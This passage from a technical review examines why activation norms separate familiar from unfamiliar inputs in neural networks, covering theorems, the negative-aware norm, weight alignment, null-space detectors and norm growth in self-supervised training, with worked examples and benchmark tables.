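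0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − ψ̄ ≤ ‖a‖∞ × ‖sign(a) − b‖₁.

Here ‖a‖∞ is the largest activation, and the last factor is twice the number of units whose signs disagree. For "dog" in the example, one sign disagrees and the largest activation is 4, so the bound is 8. The actual gap, 7 − (−1), is also 8.

In a wide layer the bound can be too loose to be useful. If 51 of 512 signs disagree, the bound is 102 times the largest activation, which exceeds the norm whenever the average activation is less than about a fifth of the largest. The true gap may be much smaller, because with ReLU only active units with a negative sign contribute to it, each adding twice its activation.

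Park and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10 to check whether training brings the norm and the top hidden logit closer together. During 200 passes through the data, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more certain, the signs matched better, and the gap between the norm and the top hidden logit narrowed. They found similar trends on house numbers and handwritten digits, with three activation functions and with and without biases. The sign match and the gap did not always change together, because a full match guarantees a zero gap but a small gap doesn't require a full match.

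The theorem concerns the l1 norm, but many detectors use the l2 norm. Park and colleagues connect the two through Hölder's inequality, which implies that the l1 norm of a vector with d entries is between 1 and √d times its l2 norm. For 512 units, √d is about 22.6, so of two inputs, the one with the larger l1 norm can easily have the smaller l2 norm.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs get lower confidence

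The proof so far does not address OOD inputs. The l1 norm can never be smaller than the top hidden logit, but it can be much larger. Suppose an unfamiliar picture gives the cat and dog network the activations (0, 5, 2). The hidden logits are 0 − 5 + 2 = −3 for "cat" and 0 − 5 − 2 = −7 for "dog", so the hidden classifier has very little confidence in either answer, but the l1 norm is 7, the same as for the cat photograph.

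For this reason, the result Park and colleagues derive for OOD inputs has an extra condition. An OOD input is certain to have a smaller norm than every ID input if its top hidden logit, plus the error bound for that logit, is below the top hidden logit of every ID input. To meet this condition, the OOD input must receive low confidence, and its active units must largely match the signs of the class the hidden classifier selects. Training uses only ID examples and does not guarantee either.

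Park and colleagues draw on existing theory for the premise that a classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but the theory supports this less than they suggest. One of their sources, *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021), proves an error bound for learning when the test data includes unknown classes. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

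Their other source is a 2022 paper that Fang, Li and colleagues later extended as *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In the extended version, Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that sees only ID data can approach the best possible detection for every distribution in a given collection. They prove that this is impossible in general when ID and OOD data may overlap. For ordinary fully connected networks, it can be impossible even without overlap, unless the set of possible inputs is finite. They find favourable cases, such as OOD images that differ clearly from the ID images in both subject and style, but conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

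Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. The negative and positive results both concern what some algorithm could learn, so they do not establish that an ordinary classifier will be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, let alone that a classifier made from the signs of its weights will be.

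The premise is therefore mainly empirical, and it holds on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues tested both quantities as detection scores on a ResNet18. Over five OOD sets, the top hidden logit had an average AUROC of 94.2%, and the l1 norm of the same layer had an average of 92.4%. Because the results differ, the two quantities can't be equal for every input. The difference fits the example above, in which an unfamiliar input activates units that count against every class and so lowers the hidden logit without lowering the norm.

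### Five ways to label the same photographs

The proof doesn't depend on what the classes mean, so the norm should work with any labels that force the network to tell images apart. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 photographs with five labelling schemes. They measured how well the l1 norm of the last hidden layer separated six OOD sets from the training photographs, and then from new CIFAR-10 photographs.

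| Labels during training | Separates OOD images from training photographs | Still works for new CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The ten true classes | yes | yes |
| Each photograph its own class, with altered copies | yes | yes |
| Each photograph its own class, without altered copies | yes | no |
| One of two labels at random | yes | no |
| The same label for every photograph | no | no |

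Random labels carry no information about what a photograph shows, so the network could fit them only by memorising individual images. The norm still became larger for those images than for OOD ones, but not for new photographs of the same kinds of object. A large norm in that network meant that the particular image had been in the training set, whereas a detector also needs to recognise new photographs of those kinds of object as familiar.

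Making each photograph its own class produced the same failure until the training also included altered copies, such as crops. Copies of a photograph share its class, so the network has to respond to what they have in common. The norm then worked for new photographs, even though the network had never received a meaningful label. Park and colleagues conclude that telling classes apart creates the gap for training images, and that including related images in each class extends it to new ones.

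When every image has the same label, the network can be perfectly accurate by giving the same output for all of them. As a result, randomly chosen photographs activated nearly the same units. To measure this, Park and colleagues computed the entropy of each unit's on/off state across the ID images. The entropy is highest, about 0.69, for a unit that is active for half of the images, and zero for one that is always on. Training raised the average entropy under the first four schemes and lowered it under the single label.

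In those four schemes, the norm also detected OOD images better when the entropy was higher. That correlation is weak evidence of causation, because each data point comes from a different stage of the same training run, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The experiment as a whole still supports the claim that the norm depends on discrimination and can work without meaningful classes. It does not distinguish between the hidden classifier and the older explanation, since neither predicts shorter vectors for OOD images in a network that gives the same output for everything.

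### Dividing by the number of active units

The hidden logit of the correct class is the sum of the activations of units with sign 1 minus the sum of the activations of units with sign −1. Training pushes the first sum up and the second down, but ReLU stops the second at zero. When the second sum is zero, the l1 norm equals the first sum and contains no information about how many units are off.

Park and colleagues argue that this number is informative because, in their CIFAR-10 network, ID images activated fewer units in the last hidden layer than OOD images did. They therefore divide the l1 norm by the l0 count and call the result the negative-aware norm (NAN):

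‖a‖NAN = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₀.

With ReLU, the negative-aware norm is the average activation of the active units. The vectors (6, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 1) both have an l1 norm of 6. The first has one active unit, so its negative-aware norm is 6/1 = 6. The second has four, so its negative-aware norm is 6/4 = 1.5.

The l2 norm also ranks the first vector higher, at 6 against about 3.2, but it is much less sensitive to small activations than the negative-aware norm. Changing (6, 0, 0, 0) to (6, 0.1, 0, 0) barely affects the l2 norm, while the negative-aware norm drops from 6 to 3.05.

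The theory motivates dividing by l0, but the proof uses the hidden logit and does not derive a ratio. On CIFAR-10, the ratio still did slightly better than the hidden logit, with an average AUROC of 94.9% against 94.2%. The whole lead came from the house-number images, where the ratio scored 99.7% and the hidden logit 94.7%. The hidden logit was marginally ahead on each of the other four OOD sets.

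For ImageNet, Park and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of images from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart. This training adds a small network, the projection head, on top of the main one, and they computed the score at the head's hidden layer, which has 2,048 units. The table gives averages over four OOD sets (iNaturalist, two collections of scenes and a collection of textures). SSD is a version of the Mahalanobis score that needs no labels, and ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far a vector lies from the main directions of the training data.

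| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-aware norm | 92.32% | 31.59% |
| ViM | 91.91% | 37.04% |
| SSD | 90.95% | 42.92% |
| Energy | 90.42% | 39.62% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.27% | 44.38% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.20% | 46.34% |
| Maximum logit | 90.05% | 42.25% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.88% | 50.06% |

The lead over ViM is small on AUROC and larger on FPR95, though distance scores did better on textures. Dividing the SSD distance by the negative-aware norm and applying ReAct raised AUROC to 94.61% and lowered FPR95 to 24.57%. The size of the active units and the distance from the training data evidently contain partly different information.

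On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the new score had an average AUROC of 95.0%, second to the nearest-neighbour score at 95.5%. Combining the two scores gave 95.8%.

The score needs no class labels, so it also works on networks trained without them. On an ImageNet ResNet50 trained to recognise altered copies of the same image, the score reached 87.6%, compared with 84.1% for the nearest-neighbour score. Park and colleagues also trained networks on a single CIFAR-10 class and treated the other nine as OOD, which gave an average AUROC of 93.7%. These networks learned to tell individual images of the class apart, so the result is consistent with the failure of the single-label scheme.

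### The collapse of the plain norm on ImageNet

When Park and colleagues removed the l0 term from their score, leaving the plain l1 norm that the theorem describes, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only to 92.40%. On the ImageNet network, which produced their best-known result, it fell from 92.32% to 57.99%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and FPR95 rose to 95.22%.

This can happen because the l1 norm is the number of active units multiplied by their average activation. If a familiar image activates 100 units at an average of 3 and an unfamiliar one activates 150 units at an average of 2, both have an l1 norm of 300. On ImageNet, the negative-aware norm, which is the average activation of the active units, was usually larger for ID images. Park and colleagues also tested 1/l0, the inverse of the number of active units, which averaged 91.5% over the same four OOD sets. ID images thus had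 fewer but stronger active units, and the two differences nearly cancelled in the l1 norm.

Counting active units (1/l0) therefore does almost as well by itself as the full score. The l1 term contributed more on a wider test with seven OOD sets, where the averages were 60.4% for the l1 norm, 84.4% for 1/l0 and 87.4% for the ratio. Much of the ratio's advantage over 1/l0 came from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, on which 1/l0 reached only 56.8% and the ratio 69.7%.

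The collapse also depends on where in the network the norm is measured. Average pooling, usually the second-to-last step in a ResNet, replaces each channel's grid of activations with its average.

| Training set | Layer | AUROC, l1 norm | AUROC, negative-aware norm | FPR95, l1 norm | FPR95, negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average pooling | 93.3% | 93.6% | 40.4% | 38.9% |
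| CIFAR-10 | projection head | 92.4% | 94.9% | 43.0% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet | average pooling | 87.1% | 86.3% | 44.7% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | projection head | 58.0% | 92.3% | 95.2% | 31.6% |

At the average pooling layer on ImageNet, the plain norm works reasonably well and the new score is slightly worse. The plain norm's 87.1% matches the result Guan and colleagues got from the average activation of an ImageNet ResNet50, which is the same score up to a constant. Park and colleagues suggest that pooling mixes activations, which keeps training from switching units off. A pooled unit is zero only if its channel is zero at every position in the image, so the l0 count can vary only a little. They list the need for a projection head as a limitation of their method.

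These rows do not isolate the effect of the layer, because the networks with and without a projection head are different networks. Comparing two layers within the ImageNet projection head is cleaner. The l1 norm of its hidden layer carried almost no information about whether an input was familiar, but the l2 norm of the 128-number embedding computed from that layer had an AUROC of 84.1%.

The theorem still holds because it is conditional. OOD inputs must have smaller norms if the signs match and their hidden confidence is low enough. On ImageNet their norms were mostly not smaller, so at least one of these conditions must have failed at the projection head. Park and colleagues did not report the hidden classifier's detection results on ImageNet, so it is unclear which one. The network's ordinary confidence did work, with the maximum logit reaching 90.05%. But those logits come from a classification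 layer that they fitted after freezing the main network, so they are weak evidence about a hidden classifier in the projection head.

A vision transformer gives a more direct comparison. Its final normalisation step can cancel the norm, so Park and colleagues added a projection head and trained only the head on ImageNet. The l1 norm of the head's hidden layer reached 63.8%, and the negative-aware norm reached 85.6%. The head's class outputs gave 83.3% with the maximum softmax probability but only 66.9% with the energy score. Whether the l1 norm failed to follow the classifier's confidence therefore depends on how one measures confidence. The l1 norm did about as badly as the energy score, which, like the hidden logit, depends on the size of the logits.

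The identity between norm and confidence thus describes some trained layers well, but the theory can't be used to tell which layers these are without checking the signs and the OOD confidence directly. The success of the negative-aware norm is not strong evidence for the identity, because on ImageNet most of that success comes from the l0 count, which is not part of the theorem.

Müller and Hein doubt that even the basic pattern holds generally, and attribute it to heavy over-training and simple networks. Park and colleagues did train their CIFAR-10 benchmark networks for 800 passes over the training data. In a large ImageNet transformer, Müller and Hein found that the typical norm differed widely from one class to another. Park and colleagues' guarantee compares an OOD input with every ID input, including those from the class with the shortest vectors. In such a network, an unfamiliar image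 could have a shorter vector than most ID images but a longer one than some images from that class.

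## How familiar inputs line up with learned weights

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) explain the norm by the direction of the activation vector, whereas the hidden-classifier account treats it as a measure of confidence. They argue that a vector keeps its length if it points in a direction that the next layer's weights amplify, and that ID vectors point in such directions more often than OOD vectors.

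The weight matrix diag(2, 0.1) doubles the first coordinate of a vector and multiplies the second by 0.1. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a length of about 3.2. The matrix turns (3, 1) into (6, 0.1), which has a length of about 6.0, and (1, 3) into (2, 0.3), which has a length of about 2.0. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular directions, and scales vectors along each one by a factor called a singular value. Here the singular directions are the two axes, and the singular values are 2 and 0.1.

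Kang and colleagues argue that trained weight matrices amplify only a few directions and that the vectors of in-distribution inputs lie mostly along them. Training doesn't fit the weights to out-of-distribution inputs, so the vectors of those inputs tend to lie partly outside these directions and shrink from layer to layer. Eventually the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate the output.

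The ratio between the lengths keeps growing only if OOD vectors also align poorly with the strong directions of later layers. A second pass through diag(2, 0.1) gives lengths of about 12.0 and 4.0, so the ratio stays near three. It doesn't grow because the first pass had already turned the shorter vector towards the strong axis.

### The optimal constant solution

A network that receives no signal from its input gives the same output every time. Kang and colleagues found that this output is often close to the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction for a network that can't see its input. For training labels y₁ to y_N and a loss L, it is the constant f that minimises

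(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ).

With cross-entropy loss, the optimal constant solution is the share of each class in the training data. If 75% of the training pictures show cats and 25% show dogs, the best prediction that ignores the input is 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". A last layer with biases of 1.1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" gives these probabilities when its input vector shrinks to zero.

With squared error, the best constant prediction is the average label. Kang and colleagues also used a Gaussian loss, for networks that predict both a number and a standard deviation. The best constant prediction for that loss is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels. If the training labels are the ages 20, 30 and 70, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is about 21.6.

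They hypothesize that predictions move towards this constant as inputs become more out-of-distribution. They tested this with eight training sets, one of which has two shifted versions.

| Training data | Shifted data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted photographs | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | artistic renditions; sketches | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
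| BREEDS, living things | new subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS, objects | new subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| Skin lesion images | patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace, faces labelled by age | blurred faces | VGG-style network |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users | DistilBERT |

Kang and colleagues used the six data sets with class labels for cross-entropy and squared error, and the skin and face images for the Gaussian loss. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its examples from the training examples. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test example came from the test set. It ranges from 0.5, when the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, to 1, when it always can. They then measured the distance between the main network's predictions and the optimal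 constant solution, over five training runs. The distance shrank as the OOD score rose, for all three losses and for both convolutional networks and the transformer.

The Gaussian networks are the most informative case because they predicted larger standard deviations for more unfamiliar inputs, an increase that outputs shrinking towards zero would not explain. A classifier does become less certain when its outputs shrink towards zero, so its behaviour alone can't show that the network returns to a particular constant.

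The evidence from text is much weaker. Kang and colleagues tested only one transformer, DistilBERT, and kept only the shifted Amazon reviews that it misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found that classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. DistilBERT's predictions on these reviews would therefore probably be closer to the class shares even if the reviews were familiar.

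Most of these tests also change the appearance of known classes, whereas the detection benchmarks in earlier sections mostly use new classes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the OOD score. A test set made only of training examples that share one feature would score high because the simple classifier could recognise that feature, even though the network would probably handle those examples well.

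Reversion to a constant output can be useful if the loss makes that constant cautious. In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network predicted the reward for each action, which was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the optimal constant solution favours declining. The network declined more often as noise increased. An ordinary classifier with the same choices almost never declined, because its training labels always named a class. On four data sets, the reward-predicting network earned increasingly more reward than the ordinary classifier as the inputs shifted further from the training data.

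For language models, the constant may come from a narrower set of examples. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) proposes that a fine-tuned model learns a "blind guess" from the fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to it, and falls back on that guess when a new question is unfamiliar. In tests on MMLU and TriviaQA, predictions moved towards the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. This extends the hypothesis about outputs to language models, but the tests examined answers, not activation norms.

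### Length and alignment inside the network

Kang and colleagues examined the mechanism itself in a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. They made the digits less familiar by rotating them and the photographs less familiar by adding noise. At each chosen layer, they computed the ratio

average of ‖Wφ(x)‖² over OOD inputs ÷ average of ‖Wφ(x)‖² over ID inputs,

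where φ(x) is the vector entering the layer and W is the layer's weight matrix. In the later layers, this ratio fell as rotation or noise increased, and it fell further with depth. The lengths are squared, so a ratio of 0.25 would mean that typical OOD vectors are about half as long.

They also measured how much of φ(x) lies along the top singular directions of W:

share = ‖projection of φ(x) onto the top directions‖² ÷ ‖φ(x)‖².

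In the two-coordinate example, the share along the strong axis is 90% for (3, 1) and 10% for (1, 3). In the trained networks, the share declined as the inputs became less familiar. Kang and colleagues also set the vector entering a late layer to zero and ran the rest of the network. The output was close to the optimal constant solution, both for cross-entropy and for squared error.

The same trends appeared in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Layer normalisation, like RMSNorm, gives its output vectors similar lengths, but multiplying them by the next weight matrix can make the lengths differ again. The ratio above uses the vector after this multiplication.

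The measurements fit the account well, but they are weaker evidence that the norm can detect unfamiliar inputs. A ratio of averages does not measure how much the two groups overlap, and Kang and colleagues did not report an AUROC for the norm. They also did not change the alignment alone to test whether the norm changed with it. They used only image networks in this part of the study.

### What the theorems assume

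The theory concerns a simpler network with ReLU layers, no biases and a single output whose sign gives one of two classes. Such a network is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. The theory assumes training by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on inputs with norm at most 1.

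The first result is a lower limit on ID norms. Suppose the network fits every training example with a margin of at least γ, meaning the output is at least γ from zero on the correct side. Suppose also that the layers above a hidden layer can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most C₀. Then a hidden vector shorter than γ/C₀ can't produce a large enough output. If the margin is 10 and the maximum stretch is 5, for example, the vector's length must be at least 2. Kang and colleagues prove that the average l2 norm for new ID inputs is also at least about γ/C₀, minus an error that shrinks as the training set grows.

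In their theorem on OOD inputs, Kang and colleagues also assume that the network is deeper and wider than some smaller network that could already fit the data. Each layer of the trained network then has one special direction. If OOD vectors at any layer have almost no length along that layer's direction, on average, the theorem gives an upper limit on the average size of the final output. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that OOD vectors do have almost no length along these directions, based on the fact that training does not use OOD inputs.

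The argument depends on weight matrices being nearly rank-one. A rank-one matrix keeps only one direction and flattens all the others. The argument comes from *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022), which measures closeness to rank one by dividing the largest singular value by the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A rank-one matrix scores 1, and a matrix with two equal singular values scores 1/√2, about 0.71.

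The proof by Kang and colleagues does not establish rank one. Their calculation shows only that the average score in a very deep network is at least about 1/√2, or 0.71. They then wrongly absorb the factor 1/√2 into a constant raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of layers, which makes the factor disappear as L grows. Without that step, the calculation allows a second direction as strong as the first.

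The final limit is also too loose. It has the form C₀(ε + c), where ε is the average length along the special direction and c is at least 1, so it is never below C₀. But C₀ already limits the total stretch, so an input no longer than 1 can never produce an output above C₀ anyway. The theorem as printed therefore does not establish that OOD outputs collapse, even when ε is zero. It describes how they could collapse, and the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

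The proof also may not apply to networks trained by gradient flow, because it requires the best possible solution of an optimisation problem, and gradient flow is only known to reach a point that meets the first-order conditions for one. Timor and colleagues also prove that gradient flow does not always find low-rank weights. In their example, a two-layer ReLU network has two units per layer and is trained on two inputs more than 90 degrees apart. A network with a rank-one first layer could fit the data perfectly, but when gradient flow started from small weights, any perfect fit it reached had a first layer of rank two.

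Weight decay can also produce low-rank weight matrices. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, prove that stronger weight decay pushes these matrices towards fewer dominant directions on average. Their proof does not assume that training finds the best possible solution. The residual connections, layer normalisation and softmax attention in real transformers violate its assumptions, but they changed the result only mildly in their experiments, which included pre-trained language models.

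Even when a matrix has one dominant direction, its other directions can matter. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has 101 directions that carry signal, but its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is only 200/100 = 2. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) rejects stable rank as a guide to compression for this reason. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) tested models trained on algorithmic tasks by keeping only the strongest directions of each matrix's change during training. Keeping 50 directions preserved about 88% of the squared size of the change, yet accuracy stayed at chance. It began to recover only at around 80 to 100 directions.

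These findings are evidence against the rank-one explanation, but much weaker evidence against the measured mechanism. This is because OOD vectors can lose length whenever a smaller share of each vector lies in the strongly amplified directions, however many such directions there are.

If the last layer has a bias, that bias is the constant that remains. Kang and colleagues also prove that the learned bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It resembles the optimal constant solution only if those examples have roughly the same class mix as the whole training set. If 90% of all examples are positive but the closest ones are evenly split, the bias is zero, while the best constant for the loss in the theorem is about 1.1.

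### Unfamiliar inputs with long vectors

Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions in their appendix. In the first, they altered handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. The altered digits had longer vectors than the originals at every measured layer, and the classifier's predictions for them were further from the optimal constant solution. Kang and colleagues suggest that the alteration aligns the vectors more closely with the weights.

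The second exception, which involved no attack, was a network that estimated people's ages. Its predictions moved towards the constant when faces were blurred, but away from it when the faces had impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The vectors became shorter with blur and longer with noise. The network also predicted higher ages for noisier faces, so Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

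In both cases, the norm and the distance from the constant still rose together, as the mechanism predicts, but unfamiliarity did not go with poor alignment. An OOD input that happens to contain a pattern the network relies on can have a large norm.

Reversion also seems to conflict with the known tendency of ReLU networks to extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, which can make a classifier more confident as an input is scaled up. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, far below the true 40,000 but far above any value in its training data. They argue that such divergence occurs in regression networks without normalisation, and that reversion occurs where softmax or normalisation limits the outputs, or where the inputs have many dimensions.

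The number of input dimensions is probably the most important of these conditions. Kang and colleagues found reversion even with squared error, which needs no softmax, and falling norms even in networks without normalisation. If a network's input is a single number, there is only one input direction, so an unfamiliar number can differ from the training data in size or sign but can't fall into a neglected direction at the first layer. An unfamiliar image can, because images have thousands of input directions.

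### The null space

In the extreme case, a matrix removes a direction. If diag(2, 0.1) becomes diag(2, 0), then (1, 3) and (1, 300) both become (2, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. The directions that a matrix maps to zero form its null space.

Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) report in *Don't forget the nullspace!* that classifiers can fail in new settings because the new data lies in the null space of the features learned from the original data. They demonstrated this in networks trained on several datasets, including rotated digits, wildlife camera photographs (TerraIncognita) and renditions of ImageNet classes. Projecting hidden vectors onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy consistently improved performance on the new data. They wanted to classify the new data correctly rather than detect it, but the failure has the same geometry as the loss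 of length in Kang and colleagues' account.

The null space also explains why a norm score depends on where the norm is measured. A vector's squared length is the sum of its squared lengths in the amplified and neglected directions. These parts are 9 and 1 for (3, 1), and 1 and 9 for (1, 3). Both total 10, so the norm before the matrix multiplication can't distinguish the two vectors, although either part alone could. Kang and colleagues measured length after the multiplication, whereas many detectors use the vector before it.

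Several detectors use only one part of the vector. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) flags an input as unfamiliar when its vector has a large component in the null space. *NECO* (2023) uses the opposite part, projecting the vector onto the main directions in which ID vectors vary. This projection should be close to zero for OOD inputs. The directions come from the data and need not match the singular directions of the weights.

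*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) combines the two parts at the last layer. An ImageNet ResNet50 has 2,048 activations feeding 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 perpendicular directions have no effect on the logits. Its method ranks all the directions by singular value and splits them into a decisive group and an insignificant group so that training vectors have about equal length in each. For far-OOD images, the insignificant part separated ID from OOD better than the full activation vector did. For near-OOD images, methods that cap or rescale activations worked better on the decisive part alone.

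Zöngür and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy training also pulls the vectors of OOD inputs towards the directions of the known classes, which makes them hard to distinguish from ID vectors in those directions. This partly contradicts Kang and colleagues, but the two accounts can both be right if OOD vectors align less well with those directions on average but still overlap heavily with ID vectors. Zöngür and colleagues' score for the insignificant part compares directions with those of training vectors and does not use length, so its success is evidence that the neglected directions contain information about familiarity, not that the norm does.

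### Nudging the input

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, proposes a way to test how familiar an input is using only the model. The test is to change the input slightly and measure the cosine similarity between a middle layer's vectors before and after the change. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The input counts as more familiar if the similarity drops a lot and less familiar if it barely drops.

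The post's author reasons that a network gives more of its internal space to the inputs it was trained on and "pinches" other regions together, partly because ReLU discards negative values. A small change to an input in a pinched region should then barely change the network's internal vector. The author compared the vectors from the third-last convolutional layer of an image network for photographs and for copies with scribbles drawn over them.

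This test measures sensitivity rather than norm, and the two can rank inputs differently. Adding (0, 0.5) to the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) from the earlier example changes their outputs under diag(2, 0.1) from (6, 0.1) and (2, 0.3) to (6, 0.15) and (2, 0.35). The longer output turns by about 0.5 degrees and the shorter one by about 1.4, because the same sideways step turns a short vector further. The more familiar input is therefore (1, 3) by the nudging test but (3, 1) by the norm. The example doesn't refute the proposal, because a single matrix lacks the pinching effect of a ReLU, but it does show that the test can't substitute for the norm.

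The published evidence is thin. One reader noted that the comparison covered only four images and that the difference did not look large. The reader also objected that a network may reasonably respond quickly to changes in some familiar regions and slowly in others. A small change may need to have a large effect near a boundary between two trained classes, but not deep inside one class. The author replied with the pinching argument, which does not address variation among familiar inputs. The author also said that another user had reproduced the method in language models.

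## How repeated training lengthens familiar representations

The alignment account describes what trained weights do to a vector, but not why training would produce long vectors for familiar inputs when the loss does not depend on length.

Repeated training lengthens familiar representations in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. A common method for images makes two altered copies of a photograph and trains the network to give both copies similar output vectors, called embeddings. The loss measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, so doubling an embedding's length leaves the loss unchanged. The length, or norm, still tracks familiarity. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. The longer they trained it, the better the norm separated CIFAR-10 photographs from those in CIFAR-100, a result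 they call "somewhat unintuitive".

In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the geometry of gradient descent.

### Why each step lengthens the vector

Let z₁ and z₂ be the embeddings of two copies of a photograph, and let φ be the angle between them. The loss is

L = −cos φ = −(z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).

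Stretching z₁ without turning it does not change L, so the gradient of L with respect to z₁ is perpendicular to z₁. The gradient's size is sin φ / ‖z₁‖. It shrinks as z₁ gets longer because moving the tip sideways by a given distance turns a long vector less than a short one.

With step size γ, gradient descent therefore moves z₁ sideways by γ sin φ / ‖z₁‖. The old vector and the step form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new vector is the long side:

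‖new z₁‖² = ‖z₁‖² + γ² sin²φ / ‖z₁‖².

The added term is never negative, so a step can lengthen the vector but never shorten it. Suppose z₁ is (1, 0), z₂ is (0, 1) and the step size is 0.5. The gradient has size 1, so z₁ moves to (1, 0.5). Its length rises from 1 to about 1.118, and the cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.447. If z₁ starts at (4, 0) instead, it moves sideways by only 0.125. Its length rises to about 4.002, and the similarity rises to about 0.031.

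Growth therefore slows as a vector gets longer. If the angle stayed at 90 degrees in this example, a vector of length 1 would reach about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 4.5 after 800, so eight times as many steps would make it only 1.7 times as long. Growth also stops once the two copies point the same way, because sin φ is then zero.

SimCLR, one of the two training methods that Draganov and colleagues studied most closely, also pushes each embedding away from the embeddings of other photographs. Its loss, InfoNCE, is

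−cos(z₁, z₂)/τ + log Σ exp(cos(z₁, zₖ)/τ),

where the sum runs over the other embeddings in the batch and τ is a constant. Every term depends only on angles, so the gradient is still perpendicular and pushing vectors apart lengthens them too. The other method, SimSiam, only pulls copies together. It applies the gradient to just one of the two copies, which keeps the network from giving every photograph the same embedding.

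*Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (2020) had already proved that the gradient is perpendicular to the vector for any loss built from angles between pairs. Draganov and colleagues credit the result that such steps lengthen the vector to *NormFace*, a 2017 paper on face verification. But *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding* (2018) uses the same geometry to argue nearly the opposite, that a perpendicular step can barely change a vector's length. It reports very similar norms across inputs when the network trains on normalised vectors.

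The step size determines which conclusion fits. A hundred steps of size 0.005 move the vector in the example about as far as one step of 0.5, but they lengthen it by about 0.1% instead of 12%. With infinitely small steps, its length would not change. The growth therefore comes from taking finite steps, and it should be weaker in networks trained with smaller steps.

### Dense regions and frequent classes

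If every update lengthens a vector, inputs that receive more updates should end up with longer vectors. Draganov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four classes. They picked a random direction in 11 dimensions as the centre of each class, scattered 1,000 points around it and used a random matrix to turn each point into an input of 64 numbers. They trained a two-layer network on these inputs with InfoNCE, pairing each point with another from its class.

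Draganov and colleagues measured the angular distance from each embedding to its tenth-nearest neighbour, which is small where embeddings are crowded together. They found that embeddings in crowded regions tended to be longer, and reason that these regions receive the most updates. However, a point in a crowded region is probably also a typical member of its class, so the confidence account would also predict a long embedding.

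Their next simulation is more convincing because it varied class frequency directly. The four classes appeared with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the more frequent classes ended up with longer embeddings on average. The effect was small, with averages roughly between 7 and 8, even though the most frequent class appeared eight times as often as the rarest.

The results in *PACE* (2026) are hard to reconcile with the claim that crowding in some directions produces long vectors. If the claim is right, an embedding's direction should help predict its length. *PACE* scaled embeddings from cosine-based training to length 1 and projected them onto their main directions of variation. Long and short embeddings were thoroughly mixed in all four random subsets of the data. Such a projection can hide local crowding, so this does not refute the simulation, but the link between density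 and length may be weak in practice.

### Results on photographs

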